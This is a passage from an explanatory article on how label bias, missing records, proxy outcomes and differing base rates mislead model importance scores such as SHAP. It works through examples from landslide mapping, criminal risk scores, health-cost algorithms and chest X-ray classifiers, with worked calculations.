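Steger and colleagues tested their models by cross-validation, repeatedly training a model on part of the data and testing it on the rest. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

All the models scored above 0.8, which landslide researchers usually consider good. The highest-scoring models were trained with 80% of the records missing and included a feature describing the bias. These models performed worst when the group checked them against the original landslides.

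As in the phone-renewal example, the test data had the same gaps as the training data. A model that predicts almost no landslides in forests is right about the remaining records. The deletions even made its task easier, because land cover now separated recorded landslides from other places better than before. Permutation and refit importance have the same weakness when computed on held-out records with these gaps. Land cover would get a high score because it predicts which landslides are missing.

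Spatial cross-validation holds out whole areas instead of scattered points, so it can expose a pattern that exists only in some parts of the map. On the synthetic map, it gave about the same accuracy as ordinary cross-validation in most cases. Its accuracy dropped, and varied more between areas, when 80% of the landslides in certain municipalities were missing from the data.

The same test did not detect the forest deletions on the synthetic map, probably because forests grow all over it and each held-out area had the same kind of gap. On the Austrian data, spatial accuracy was lower in both experiments. Such drops are common for real landscapes, whose parts differ in many ways, so they do not prove that records are missing.

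### Using the biased feature in training but not in prediction

Mixed-effects models avoided much of the damage. They give each group of places, such as a land cover class or a municipality, its own adjustment to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{m}{1-m}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_px_p+\gamma_g,\qquad \gamma_g\sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

Here $\gamma_g$ is the adjustment for group $g$, called a random intercept. The model estimates it together with the other effects, but the analyst sets it to zero when making predictions. The forest landslides therefore influence the estimated effect of slope, but the low number of records in forests doesn't make forests look safe.

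This works well for deleted records because deletion lowers all the log-odds in forests by the same amount. Suppose that people keep a fifth of the landslide records in forests and remove the rest from the data, instead of turning them into negative cases. The odds in forests are then a fifth of what they were, so the log-odds all fall by $\ln 5=1.61$, which a single adjustment for forests can absorb exactly.

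For the heavily depleted inventories, mixed-effects models produced the maps closest to those from the original data. In the municipality experiment, these models also predicted the original landslides best. They had lower cross-validated accuracy than the models with a bias-describing feature, so an analyst choosing by accuracy would have rejected them. Steger and colleagues advise leaving out features directly associated with missing records, even if they improve accuracy or automatic feature selection picks them.

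However, if forests really do make slopes safer, setting the adjustment to zero removes that effect from the predictions along with the bias. The model can't separate the part of the adjustment that comes from missing records from the part that comes from the trees.

The method also failed in the Molasse zone, an area of gentler ground that covers 3% of the Austrian study area. The original inventory had three landslides there, of which one remained after the 20% deletion and none after the 80% deletion. Every model trained on the most depleted inventory, including the mixed-effects models, predicted that the zone was stable regardless of its slopes. The zone lies entirely within the municipalities where landslides were deleted, so the models could not separate the effect of its rocks from the effect of poor records.

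### Where people looked for mites

Records of animals and plants have a similar problem, since people can only find a species where they look for it. Pepato, Vidigal and Klimov (2019), in *Evaluating the boundaries of marine biogeographic regions of the Southwestern Atlantic*, modelled where three species of marine mites live along Brazil's coast. They used Maxent, which compares the places where people found a species with random places in the surrounding area, called background points.

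The researchers ran the program once with ordinary background points and once with a correction for sampling effort. The correction draws more background points from areas near the sites they had visited, so the program compares the places with mites to other places where someone might have found them.

| Species | Correction | Leading predictor and its contribution | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rhombognathus*, northeastern | No | Light at the sea floor, 51% | 0.946 |
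| *Rhombognathus*, northeastern | Yes | Sea surface temperature, 65% | 0.862 |
| *Rhombognathus*, southeastern | No | Depth, 52% | 0.960 |
| *Rhombognathus*, southeastern | Yes | Sea surface temperature, 77% | 0.864 |
| *Agauopsis legionium* | No | Light at the sea floor, 61% | 0.846 |
| *Agauopsis legionium* | Yes | Light at the sea floor, 37% | 0.737 |

For the northeastern species, temperature contributed only 4% before the correction. For *Agauopsis legionium*, light remained the largest contributor after the correction, but precipitation in the coldest quarter, which had contributed nothing before, became the most informative predictor when used alone.

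Unlike the landslide experiment, this one has no complete record for checking which version is right. The mites live on rocky shores, so light and depth may reflect both where they live and where people collected them. Pepato and colleagues also tuned the program separately for each version, which may explain some of the differences. Distinguishing places with mites from similar places nearby is harder than distinguishing them from the whole coastal strip, so the lower AUC is not evidence against the correction.

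### Predicting arrest instead of crime

A proxy label can mislead a model even when no records are missing. Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whether to detain people after an arrest. They want to know whether someone will commit a crime, but the training data record only whether people were arrested or convicted again. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove that adding features to a model trained on such labels can make its predictions worse, although many analysts include every available feature because they assume extra information can't do harm.

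Let $Y$ be the true outcome, $Y'$ the proxy label, $Z$ the feature in question and $X$ the other features. Let $\hat Y_{X,Z}$ be the best prediction of the proxy from all the features, and $\hat Y_X$ the best prediction without $Z$. Their theorem gives the difference between the two in squared error on the true outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat Y_{X,Z}-Y)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat Y_X-Y)^2\bigr]=\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X)]-\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y'\mid X,Z)]\Bigr)-2\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y_{X,Z},Y\mid X)\bigr].$$

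If the left side is positive, including $Z$ makes predictions of the true outcome worse. The large bracket is how much $Z$ reduces the error on the proxy, which equals the refit importance of $Z$ for squared error and perfectly fitted models. The last term measures how much the full prediction and the true outcome vary together among cases with the same $X$. Including a feature with high refit importance for the proxy therefore worsens predictions of the true outcome unless the last term is large enough to outweigh that importance.

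In the example with steep and forested places, forest is unrelated to landslides among places with the same slope, so the theorem's last term is zero. The forest feature lowers the squared error on the records by 0.0133 and raises the squared error on the true landslides by the same amount.

The condition is simpler if the prediction is linear in $Z$. It is then better to leave $Z$ out if, among cases with the same values of the other features, $Z$ is correlated with the proxy but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction. An analyst can compute the correlation with the proxy from the data, but needs an assumption or better labels to determine the correlation with the true outcome.

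Opposite signs are sufficient but not necessary. Let $w'$ be the weight of $Z$ in the best linear prediction of the proxy, and $w$ its weight in the best linear prediction of the true outcome. In the linear case, the theorem's right side becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Z\mid X)]\;w'\,(w'-2w).$$

So including $Z$ helps only if $w$ has the same sign as $w'$ and is more than half as large in magnitude. Even with the right sign, a feature can do harm if the model weights it too heavily.

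If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by noise independent of the features, extra features are harmless. This fits the earlier result that random errors preserve the order of SHAP values.

### How a neighbourhood's score can reverse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate the condition with a simulated population in which each person lives in a neighbourhood with a certain level of policing. Arrests depend on the person's behaviour and the level of policing, and people who offended in the past are more likely to offend again. The model predicts future arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood.

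Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood and the other in a lightly policed one. Suppose also that where people live does not affect how they behave. The person from the heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer crimes, because it takes fewer crimes there to be arrested the same number of times. That person is therefore less likely to offend in future, but may still be more likely to be arrested.

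Past arrests are a collider, a variable with two causes, which here are policing and behaviour. These causes are unrelated in the whole population but negatively related among people with the same arrest record, because the more one contributed to that record, the less the other did.

In the simulation, all variables have mean 0 and variance 1. Let $\alpha$ be the effect of policing on arrests, $\beta$ its effect on behaviour, $\gamma$ the effect of behaviour on arrests, and $\delta$ the covariance between the parts of past and future behaviour that don't depend on the neighbourhood. For $\beta=0$, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive

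$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{future behaviour},\text{policing}\mid\text{past arrests})=-\alpha\gamma\delta.$$

The corresponding covariance with future arrests is never negative in their model. With $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$ all set to 0.4, as in their simulation, the two covariances are −0.064 and +0.310. One can also work out the weights of the best linear predictions:

| Outcome to predict | Weight of past arrests | Weight of policing in the neighbourhood |
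|---|---|---|
| Future arrests (proxy label) | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Future offending (true outcome) | 0.19 | −0.08 |

All averages are zero, so a feature's marginal SHAP value is its weight times its value. For someone whose neighbourhood has policing one standard deviation above average, the SHAP value of neighbourhood is +0.37 in the arrest model and −0.08 in a model of actual offending. The order of the features also changes, with neighbourhood having nearly five times the weight of past arrests in the arrest model but less than half their weight in the offending model.

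Neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour here, so even the score of −0.08 does not measure such an effect. Neighbourhood helps to predict offending because the correct interpretation of an arrest record depends on it.

The reversal depends on a weak link between neighbourhood and behaviour. With the other parameters at 0.4, the sign for true offending turns positive once $\beta$ exceeds about 0.09. Leaving out neighbourhood still gives better predictions of offending until $\beta$ reaches about 0.38, because the arrest model gives neighbourhood more than twice the weight it should have for predicting offending.

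The group also used data on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. The data record new arrests but not undetected crimes, so the researchers simulated future offending under different assumptions. A model using only age and past arrests predicted offending better than one that also used location if people arrested in heavily policed areas were assumed to be less likely to offend than others of the same age and record. The model with location did better if they were assumed to be sufficiently more likely to offend. Neither the experiment nor the real arrest data can show which assumption is true of the county.

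### Predicting health costs instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compares a proxy outcome, health care costs, with a more direct measure of illness. It examines a widely used program whose risk scores help health systems in the United States find patients who need extra care. The program predicts patients' costs instead of their illnesses. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same risk score, Black patients were considerably sicker. Correcting this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

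Zanger-Tishler and colleagues asked whether choosing different features would help if costs were the only available label. They used a synthetic version of the same data, which the original researchers had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted future costs. One used 150 predictors covering patients' current health, past costs, age, sex and race, and the other used 128 predictors, all about current health.

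The researchers then counted how many of the highest-scoring patients had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model selected more of these patients at every programme size they considered, and it also selected more Black patients.

Past costs and demographic features therefore made the model worse at finding sick patients. The study removed all 22 of these predictors together and did not compute importance scores, so it doesn't establish which of them made the model worse or whether any predicted costs and illness in opposite directions. But a feature that predicts future costs can rank high in such a model even if it predicts illness poorly.

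Changing the label addresses the problem more directly. *Dissecting racial bias* took this approach, and *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* supports it with a different measure, based on how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among patients classed as high-risk by total costs, Black and white patients differed by 0.47 on this measure. When the researchers classed patients by active chronic conditions instead, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Among lower-risk patients, however, significant differences remained with every label they tried.

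### Features that reveal the group

If past decisions were unfair to one group, removing group membership from the features may only hide the problem. *Study of the influence of a biased database* (2025) simulated the selection of candidates for job interviews using biased past decisions. With all variables available, the model relied on those involved in the bias and gave no significant weight to others correlated with them. After the researchers removed the variables responsible for the bias, the correlated ones became significant when the correlation was strong or the data were highly biased. The study measured the statistical significance of regression weights, which is closer to an importance score than accuracy is.

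When a model isn't given group membership, how much label bias it learns depends on how well the other features reveal the group. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's programme that admissions officers had each scored from 4 to 20 points. The researchers raised men's scores by an average of $d$ points and lowered women's by the same amount, then trained models on the altered scores without giving them the applicants' gender. The models' main inputs were text embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a language model computes from a document.

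To measure the bias, the researchers made a male and a female version of each application by changing names, pronouns and similar cues. They derive that the average difference between the predictions for the two versions is

$$\text{difference with the original scores}+2d\times\text{change in the predicted probability of being male}.$$

The last factor was 0.91, close to its maximum of 1, so a bias of one point in each direction adds about 1.8 points to the difference. The embeddings revealed gender almost perfectly, but a chart of the model's importance scores would have no bar for gender because the model would spread gender's influence over hundreds of unnamed embedding dimensions.

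Even with the original scores, the models favoured the female versions by 0.64 points, give or take 0.56. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings miss something that matters for admission and is correlated with gender, so the model uses gender cues in its place. Models with more information about applicants showed almost no difference. High importance for a feature that reveals group membership therefore doesn't prove that the labels are biased, because a missing feature can have the same effect. Isley and colleagues' remedy is to replace the embeddings with scores on criteria defined by experts.

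Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) tested the effect across seven datasets in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*. They changed some or all of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative in the training data, which amounts to a lower recording probability for that group. They left the test labels unchanged. They also measured how well a model could predict group membership from the features, using AUC. They call features that predict group membership "proxies", which is a different use of the word from "proxy label". The table shows the difference between the two groups in the share of positives that the model finds, for five of their eight comparisons.

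| Data and groups | AUC for predicting the group | Difference with original labels | Difference with all the group's positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, gender | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Violent crime by community, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Income, gender | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Reoffending, ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Employment, ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

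The label errors increased the difference between the groups most where the features predicted the group well. Relabelling only 20% of the positives raised the difference for the income data from 0.08 to 0.21. To test whether the features were responsible, Ceccon and colleagues removed the features most correlated with the group one by one. The same label errors then had a smaller effect on the difference, especially for the income data.

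The errors still affected the models in the last two rows, even though the differences there are small. These models couldn't tell the groups apart well, so they lowered their predictions for everyone and found fewer positives in the advantaged group too. Removing features that reveal group membership can thus make a model treat groups more equally without making it more accurate, much as dropping land cover spread the effect of the missing landslides to slope.

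The researchers combine three measures into a "data bias profile." The first compares the sizes of the groups, the second is the AUC for predicting group membership, and the third compares how well a model separates positives from negatives in each group. Analysts can compute all three without clean labels. As the researchers added label errors, the third measure rose in most of the datasets but barely changed in the reoffending data.

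The profile helped predict when removing a feature would reduce unequal treatment. In the income data, where marital status defined the groups, removing the feature most correlated with the group greatly reduced unequal treatment. In the employment data, where the features reveal the group less well, removing the most correlated feature made almost no difference. But the profile has no thresholds for how much bias is too much. Ceccon and colleagues also warn that it may be impossible to tell biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ.

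## Different base rates between regions, hospitals and groups

A feature can get a high importance score just because it is common in the places where the outcome is common, even when every record is complete and correct.

### A feature that only marks a region

Suppose that a disease affects 5% of people in the north of a country and 40% of people in the south, and that the two regions have equal populations. A certain brand of tea has no effect on the disease, but 10% of northerners and 90% of southerners drink it. Nine in ten of the people who drink this tea are therefore southerners, and their risk is

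$$0.9\times0.40+0.1\times0.05=0.365.$$

For everyone else it is $0.1\times0.40+0.9\times0.05=0.085$.

A model with the tea as its only feature predicts these two risks. The average prediction is 0.225, so the tea gets a SHAP value of +0.14 for everyone who drinks it and −0.14 for everyone who doesn't. On held-out people, the model's AUC is only 0.5 within either region but 0.70 across both, so a test that pools the regions would seem to confirm that the tea matters.

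For any feature $X$ that has no effect inside the regions, the difference in pooled risk is

$$(\pi_{\text{south}}-\pi_{\text{north}})\,\bigl[P(\text{south}\mid X=1)-P(\text{south}\mid X=0)\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ is a region's base rate. Here that is $0.35\times0.8=0.28$. The feature earns importance only if the base rates differ and it helps to tell the regions apart.

With region added, the model predicts 0.40 for every southerner and 0.05 for every northerner. Marginal SHAP then gives the tea a score of 0 for a southerner who drinks it, because changing the tea without changing region never changes the prediction. Region gets the whole 0.175 difference between the southerner's prediction and the average prediction.

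Conditional SHAP takes into account that someone who drinks the tea probably lives in the south. Knowing only about the tea raises the expected prediction from 0.225 to 0.365, while knowing the region makes the tea irrelevant:

$$\phi_{\text{tea}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.365-0.225)+(0.40-0.40)\bigr]=0.07,$$

$$\phi_{\text{region}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.40-0.225)+(0.40-0.365)\bigr]=0.105.$$

Both results are correct. Marginal SHAP measures how the prediction changes when only the tea entry changes, and conditional SHAP measures how much knowing the tea entry changes the expected prediction. A doctor who knows where a patient lives needs marginal SHAP, but someone analysing a survey that didn't ask for the region might want conditional SHAP. For a southerner who doesn't drink the tea, conditional SHAP gives the tea −0.07 and region 0.245, although the predicted risk is the same 0.40.

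The importance score for region doesn't show why region matters. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, list two kinds of reason. The causes of a disease, such as diet, genes and exposure to pollution, vary from place to place, and so do the ways clinics observe and record their patients. The score can reflect any mixture of these.

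### Choosing the background data

Local SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background data, so a background with a different base rate gives different scores. The table shows marginal SHAP values for the same southern tea drinker.

| Background data | Tea, in the model without region | Region, in the model with region |
|---|---|---|
| North only | 0.252 | 0.35 |
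| South only | 0.028 | 0 |
| Whole population | 0.14 | 0.175 |
| Equal numbers of sick and healthy people | 0.109 | 0.127 |

Each whole-population score is the average of the scores for north and south. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves more generally that SHAP values for a background distribution are the average of the values from comparing the case with each member of the background separately.

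The sign of a feature's score can also change with the choice of background data. In an example from *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), the four features of one case have scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 against a background of zeros, but −3.85, −3.23, −2.34 and −0.93 against a background of 100 random cases.

Changing the background changes the quantity that SHAP estimates, as *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out, so none of these scores is a mistake. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to fit the intended comparison. For example, a background of southerners helps explain why a southerner's predicted risk is higher than other southerners', while a background of the whole population helps explain why it is higher than the national average.

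An analyst can also separate the two comparisons:

$$f(x)-\bar f_{\text{all}}=\bigl[f(x)-\bar f_{\text{own}}\bigr]+\bigl[\bar f_{\text{own}}-\bar f_{\text{all}}\bigr].$$

Here $\bar f_{\text{own}}$ is the average prediction in the person's region and $\bar f_{\text{all}}$ is the average for everyone. SHAP with a background from the same region divides the first bracket among the features. The second bracket is the regional average minus the overall average. In the model that includes region, the first bracket is 0 for the tea drinker and the second is 0.175, so the whole 0.175 comes from living in the south.

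The model without region splits 0.14 into 0.028 and 0.112. Tea still gets a small score within the south, where it has no effect, because the model has no feature that separates southerners from northerners. Using a regional background therefore doesn't correct for leaving region out of the model.

Comparing importance scores between people from different regions requires a common background. The model without region predicts 0.365 for everyone who drinks the tea, but the tea's score is 0.252 for a northerner and 0.028 for a southerner when each is compared with their own region. With any shared background, the two scores are equal.

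Some analysts use equal numbers of positive and negative cases as the background. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) compared this with a background in which 8.8% of patients were positive. The order of the features varied, but the most and least important stayed about the same. Balancing also removed most of the points that looked abnormal in the SHAP plot. This doesn't necessarily make the plot more accurate, since a balanced background describes a population in which half the people are positive.

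### When the hospital predicts the disease

Medical images can reveal which hospital they came from, so a model can use the hospital's base rate without having the hospital as a feature. *When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) examined this with four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as a hospital. Some base rates differed greatly between collections. Edema (fluid in the lungs), for example, appeared in 26% of the images in one and 1.2% in another.

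For each of nine labels and each ordered pair of hospitals, the researchers trained one network on images from the first hospital only and another on images from both. They tested both networks on held-out images from both hospitals, and measured accuracy separately for patients with and without the label at each hospital. They scored each network by its lowest accuracy across these four groups.

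Adding the second hospital's images lowered this accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, or 43%. This is surprising, because the addition made the training data more like the test data. When Compton and colleagues kept the amount of training data constant, the share rose to 51%.

The pattern of errors suggests that the networks were using the hospital to predict the disease. A model that does this becomes more accurate for sick patients at the hospital with the higher base rate and for healthy patients at the other, and less accurate for everyone else. Accuracy changed this way in 37 of the 47 harmful cases.

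For most diseases, adding another hospital's data did more harm the rarer the disease was there relative to the original hospital. Predictions from a regression on the logarithm of this prevalence ratio, the disease and their interactions had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes. The ratio is clearly not the whole explanation, because prevalence differed substantially between hospitals for both pneumonia and enlarged hearts, yet adding data almost always helped with enlarged hearts and often hurt with pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest this is because pneumonia is harder to recognise, which makes the hospital more useful as a clue.

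A network can easily find that clue in an X-ray. One that saw only the central 8 × 8 pixels could tell two of the collections from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows hospital signals in tissue images too, which have a pink tint at one hospital and a more purple one at another.

Compton and colleagues didn't compute importance scores, but their results show why a heatmap could miss the problem. The centre of the image contains information that identifies the hospital, so a model could be using that information even if its heatmap is concentrated on the chest. Comparing accuracy across the four groups is a better way to detect this.

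One remedy is to remove healthy patients from the hospital with the lower base rate until the rates match. This improved on the unbalanced data in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had made results worse, but only 33 of those 45 networks beat the one trained on a single hospital. Balancing also worsened results in 26 of the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, probably because it discards data.

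Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, adjust the predictions instead. If $r$ is the predicted risk in a group with base rate $\pi_g$, they convert it to the risk $r^*$ at a common base rate $\pi^*$:

$$\frac{r^*}{1-r^*}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}.$$

In the tea example, this gives northerners and southerners the same predicted risk, so both tea and region score 0. On the log-odds scale, it subtracts the same constant from every prediction in a group, so differences within the group don't change.

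One experiment used models that look for a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest drains, and 75% of the positive training images showed a drain. A standard network had an AUC of 0.23 on a test set where the healthy patients had drains and the sick ones did not. Recalibrating the images with and without drains to a common base rate raised the AUC to 0.73, so the network had learned signs of the disease as well as signs of the drain. On a test set where the sick patients had drains and the healthy ones did not, recalibration lowered the AUC from 0.995 to 0.73.

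The method requires knowing each patient's group. It also removes real differences in risk along with misleading ones, so the adjusted predictions for southerners in the tea example would be too low if $\pi^*$ were the national base rate.

### Different patients or different care

The same recorded sign can mean different things at two hospitals. Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026), in *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, give an example with invented numbers. A computer flags patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It correctly classifies 90% of patients with sepsis and 90% of those without it at both hospitals. But 30% of the patients at the first hospital have sepsis and 70% at the second. The chance that a flagged patient really has it is

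$$\frac{0.3\times0.9}{0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.1}=79.4\%$$

at the first hospital and 95.5% at the second.

Suppose 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of those without it die at both hospitals. Then 67.6% of flagged patients die at the first hospital and 77.3% at the second, even though sepsis is equally deadly at both. Someone who sees only flags and deaths might conclude that the second hospital gives worse care.

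Shahin and colleagues show that exactly the same records could also arise if the flag were always right but the hospitals' death rates differed.

| Values at the first and second hospital | Different patients | Different care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 30%, 70% | 34%, 66% |
| Errors in the flag | 10%, 10% | 0%, 0% |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis | 80%, 80% | 67.6%, 77.3% |
| Deaths among patients without sepsis | 20%, 20% | 22.7%, 32.4% |
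| Effect of moving a patient with sepsis from the first hospital to the second | None | 9.6 points higher risk of death |

Importance scores can't separate these explanations either. The best prediction of death given the flag and the hospital is the same in both columns, and being at the second hospital adds 0.096 to it. If the hospitals have equal numbers of patients, marginal SHAP gives the hospital +0.048 for patients at the second and −0.048 for patients at the first. This score reflects unmeasured illness in one explanation and the hospital's effect on its patients in the other.

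About 340 flagged patients per hospital would usually be enough to detect the gap in deaths, but more records of the same kind could not explain it. Equal death rates among flagged patients would not prove that the hospitals are alike either, because differences in patients and in care can offset each other.

Additional measurements can settle the question. If a test established every patient's true sepsis status, one could directly compare deaths among patients with sepsis at the two hospitals. Two imperfect tests would also be enough if every patient takes both, their errors are independent of each other and of the outcome, their error rates are the same at both hospitals, and the share of patients with sepsis differs between the hospitals. A separate study of the flag's accuracy would also help, because in this example differences between patients can explain the whole gap only if the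 flag's error rate is at least about 6.3%.

Shahin and colleagues describe a related problem with laboratory tests. When a doctor doesn't order a lactate test, analysts often enter a code such as −1 for the missing result. The lactate feature then also records whether the doctor ordered the test, which depends on how ill the patient seemed and on local habits. A high importance score for lactate may therefore partly reflect the doctor's suspicion that the patient was ill, rather than the measured lactate level.

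### Separate rankings for each region

Another approach is to train a model for each region and compare the importance scores. In *Spatial Heterogeneity-Aware Multi-Hazard Susceptibility and Risk Mapping at Regional Scale*, Mundayatt, Anil and colleagues (2026) did this for floods and landslides in Nepal and the Indian state of Kerala. They divided each area into four ecological zones, then trained some random forests on a single zone and let others use data from across zone boundaries. The table shows the feature with the highest average absolute SHAP value in Kerala.

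| Models | Floods | Landslides |
|---|---|---|
| Across zones | Elevation | Terrain ruggedness |
| Most ecologically sensitive zone | Land cover | Distance to faults |
| Moderately sensitive zone | Population density | Drainage density |
| Least sensitive zone | Elevation | Terrain ruggedness |
| Outside the sensitive zones | Land cover | Terrain ruggedness |

In Nepal, the highest-ranked feature for floods also varied between zones, but precipitation and distance to faults were the two highest-ranked features for landslides in every set of models.

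A single ranking for all of Kerala would hide differences between the models. But these differences don't show that landslides have different causes in each zone, because Mundayatt and colleagues selected features separately for each zone. For example, drainage density ranked first for landslides in the moderately sensitive zone but wasn't available to the cross-zone landslide models.

Global scores also depend on how much a feature varies. If a linear model gives elevation the same effect per metre in two zones, but elevation varies ten times as much in one zone, elevation scores ten times as high there. A fairer comparison would use the same features in both zones and measure the effect of the same change in elevation.

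The agreement in Nepal is not strong evidence either, because the single-zone landslide models had an average AUC of 0.555, barely better than guessing. Population density was among the top five features in all the Nepal landslide results. This may partly reflect where people report landslides, since the inventory includes public reports.

The cross-zone models had higher AUCs for both hazards in both places, including 0.886 against 0.728 for floods in Nepal. But the researchers tested the single-zone models within one zone at a time, while a cross-zone model's test sites could lie in several zones. As with the tea, some of the increase in AUC may come from distinguishing zones with different base rates.

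### Searching for groups with unusual importance

Analysts don't always know in advance which groups to compare. Chang, Fishman and Neel (2023), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, developed an algorithm that searches for groups in which a feature has an unusually high or low average score. For a group $g$, it looks for large values of

$$\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\phi_j(X)\mid g]-\mathbb{E}[\phi_j(X)]\,\Bigr|.$$

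The groups can combine several characteristics, such as race, sex and age. In about half the comparisons, these combined groups had larger disparities than any group defined by a single characteristic.

Chang and colleagues searched data on reoffending and found a group for which the number of prior offences had much more influence on predictions. The group consisted largely of Native American and African American men and made up about 9% of the training data. The model was about 1% less accurate for this group. Training a separate model for the group raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. Chang and colleagues suggest investigating whether differences in policing had affected the records of prior offences or reoffending.

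The search identifies where to investigate, but it can't establish that the labels are biased. It averages signed scores, so a group can stand out just because its members have unusual feature values. In the model without region, the tea's average SHAP value is 0 for the whole population, +0.112 in the south and −0.112 in the north, although the model treats everyone who drinks the tea alike. Chang and colleagues warn that a disparity in importance doesn't guarantee unfairness, and some of the groups they found had better results than average on some measures.

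### Can heatmaps reveal errors at a new hospital?

*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested whether heatmaps can help hospitals detect mistakes by a model trained elsewhere. The study used two networks trained on X-rays from one American hospital and evaluated 303,768 decisions per network at that hospital, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

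For each decision, they measured how strongly the heatmap concentrated on the chest by dividing the share of the attribution inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest occupies. A value of 1 means no concentration. If heatmaps reveal errors, this value should be lower for false alarms than for correct detections.

The heatmaps did change between hospitals. The convolutional network's heatmaps were less concentrated at Stanford for five of the six findings compared, and in Hanoi for four of ten. The vision transformer's heatmaps became more concentrated for some findings and less concentrated for others. A hospital could therefore use heatmaps to notice that its images differ from the training data, but not to judge whether the model has become less reliable.

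Heatmaps were poor at identifying individual errors. For the convolutional network, heatmap concentration separated correct detections from false alarms with an AUC of 0.484 at the training hospital, 0.487 at Stanford and 0.618 in Hanoi. The network's confidence did better at all three sites. The researchers also added heatmap concentration to an error detector built from confidence measures at the training hospital. The confidence intervals rule out an AUC improvement of more than 0.011 for either network at any site.

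In Hanoi, the addition made the detector for the convolutional network worse. More concentrated heatmaps had gone with slightly more errors at the training hospital, but they went with fewer in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues attribute much of this reversal to the mix of findings. Some findings produce more concentrated heatmaps than others, and the hospitals differed in how often each finding occurred and in its rate of false alarms. Among detections of the same finding, concentration was almost useless for predicting errors at both hospitals.

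Refitting the detector with labelled cases from each hospital made heatmaps somewhat more useful for spotting missed findings at the new hospitals, but didn't make them useful for spotting false alarms. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using such cases to reset the models' decision thresholds instead. With the original thresholds, the convolutional network detected less than 1% of edema cases at Stanford, compared with 42% at the training hospital, although it still ranked patients with edema above others fairly well.

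## How one model's credit is divided among correlated features

Correlated features carry some of the same information, and attribution methods divide the credit for it differently. Two methods can therefore give different scores for the same fitted model, even when the labels are perfect.

### One model, two explanations

A simple model outputs its first feature and ignores its second, so $f(x)=x_1$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. When both features equal 1, the model predicts 1. Its average prediction is 0, so the two SHAP values must add up to 1.

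| Features one knows | Expected prediction, marginal SHAP | Expected prediction, conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $X_1=1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $X_2=1$ | 0 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two methods differ only when one knows $X_2$ alone. The expected prediction then stays at 0 for marginal SHAP but rises to 0.9 for conditional SHAP, because $X_1$ averages 0.9 among cases with $X_2=1$. Averaging over the two orders in which one can learn the features gives, for marginal SHAP,

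$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0)\bigr]=1,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0,$$

and for conditional SHAP

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-0)+(1-0.9)\bigr]=0.55,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(0.9-0)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.45.$$

The global scores show the same pattern. The average absolute SHAP values are 0.80 and 0 for the marginal version and 0.50 and 0.36 for the conditional version.

### Faithful to the model or to the data

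In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that marginal and conditional SHAP are useful for different purposes. Marginal SHAP is faithful to the model, which ignores $X_2$, while conditional SHAP is faithful to the data, in which $X_2$ predicts $X_1$ well.

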